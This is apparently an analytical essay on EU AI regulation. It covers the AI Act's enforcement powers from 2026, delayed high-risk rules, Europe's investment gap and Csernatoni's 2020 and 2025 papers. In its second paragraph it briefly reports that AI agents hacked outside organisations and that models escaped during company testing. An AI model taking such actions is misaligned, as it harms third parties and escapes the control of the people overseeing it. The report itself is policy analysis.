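The 2020 paper called for rules that the EU could enforce. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order the companies to reduce risks, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm WSGR. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market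 access* that the Commission's powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

The staff is small for the task. The evaluation unit had 36 people days before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Its first large case may come soon. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and formal investigations could open as early as December (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). It is uncertain whether the law covers models that escape while a company is still testing them (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

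The evidence for the Brussels effect is partial. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so the largest American developers have accepted European rules in some form. For the Brussels effect to hold, they must also apply those rules outside Europe, and their signatures don't show whether they do.

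Meanwhile, the EU has loosened or delayed other parts of its programme. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. In June 2026 the Parliament approved changes to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council then gave its final approval, EUbusiness reported on 29 June in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

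The changes postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. One reason was that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the technical standards. The changes also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people without their consent.

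Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. The delay also weakens the 2020 paper's claim that Europe would gain from moving first. Europe legislated early, but companies will not have to follow the main high-risk rules until more than seven years after the paper came out.

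### Investment, models and Csernatoni's later paper

Europe still lacks scale and capital. Csernatoni took her main figures from a 2024 report on the EU economy by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. The 2016 figures covered other kinds of investment and included Britain, so the comparison does not prove that the gap has widened, but there is no sign in it that the gap is closing.

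Only 11% of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030, though the share has probably risen since. Of the foundation models (large models on which others build products) released since 2017, 73% came from the United States and 15% from China, leaving at most 12% for Europe and everyone else. Europe has its own developers, such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, but Csernatoni wrote that they struggled to compete because they lacked capital. Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70% of the European cloud market.

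The EU has begun to spend more. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a €50 billion AI investment initiative. By comparison, Stargate, an American data-centre venture, had commitments of $500 billion.

Csernatoni identified much the same problems in 2025 as in 2020: too little money, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. In 2020 she and her co-authors worried about overregulation, but her main warning in 2025 was that deregulation would give up democratic safeguards without fixing the real causes of Europe's weakness.

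Her evidence on those causes is mixed. She attributed American and Chinese dominance partly to state-backed investment and denied that looser rules explained it, yet she described Stargate as privately funded. She also accepted that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters entrepreneurs and investors. If so, regulation does some harm, even if less than critics think.

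She also called for a "third way", a phrase the 2020 paper had rejected, but in 2025 she used it to mean combining strong regulation with an ambitious industrial policy, so she was not contradicting herself. She did put more emphasis on sovereignty, which the 2020 paper had warned against stressing too much. After Trump returned to office, she considered European control of critical technology necessary, and pointed to reports that Washington was willing to use access to the Starlink satellite network to put pressure on Ukraine. Brattberg and Rugova had no part in the 2025 paper, which presents her own views.

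Events have so far supported her later position on relations with Washington. Brussels failed to persuade Trump to support a global agreement on AI, according to the *Financial Times* article in Uuk's newsletter, and renewed its efforts after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, all forums the 2020 paper recommended. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expected it to take time.
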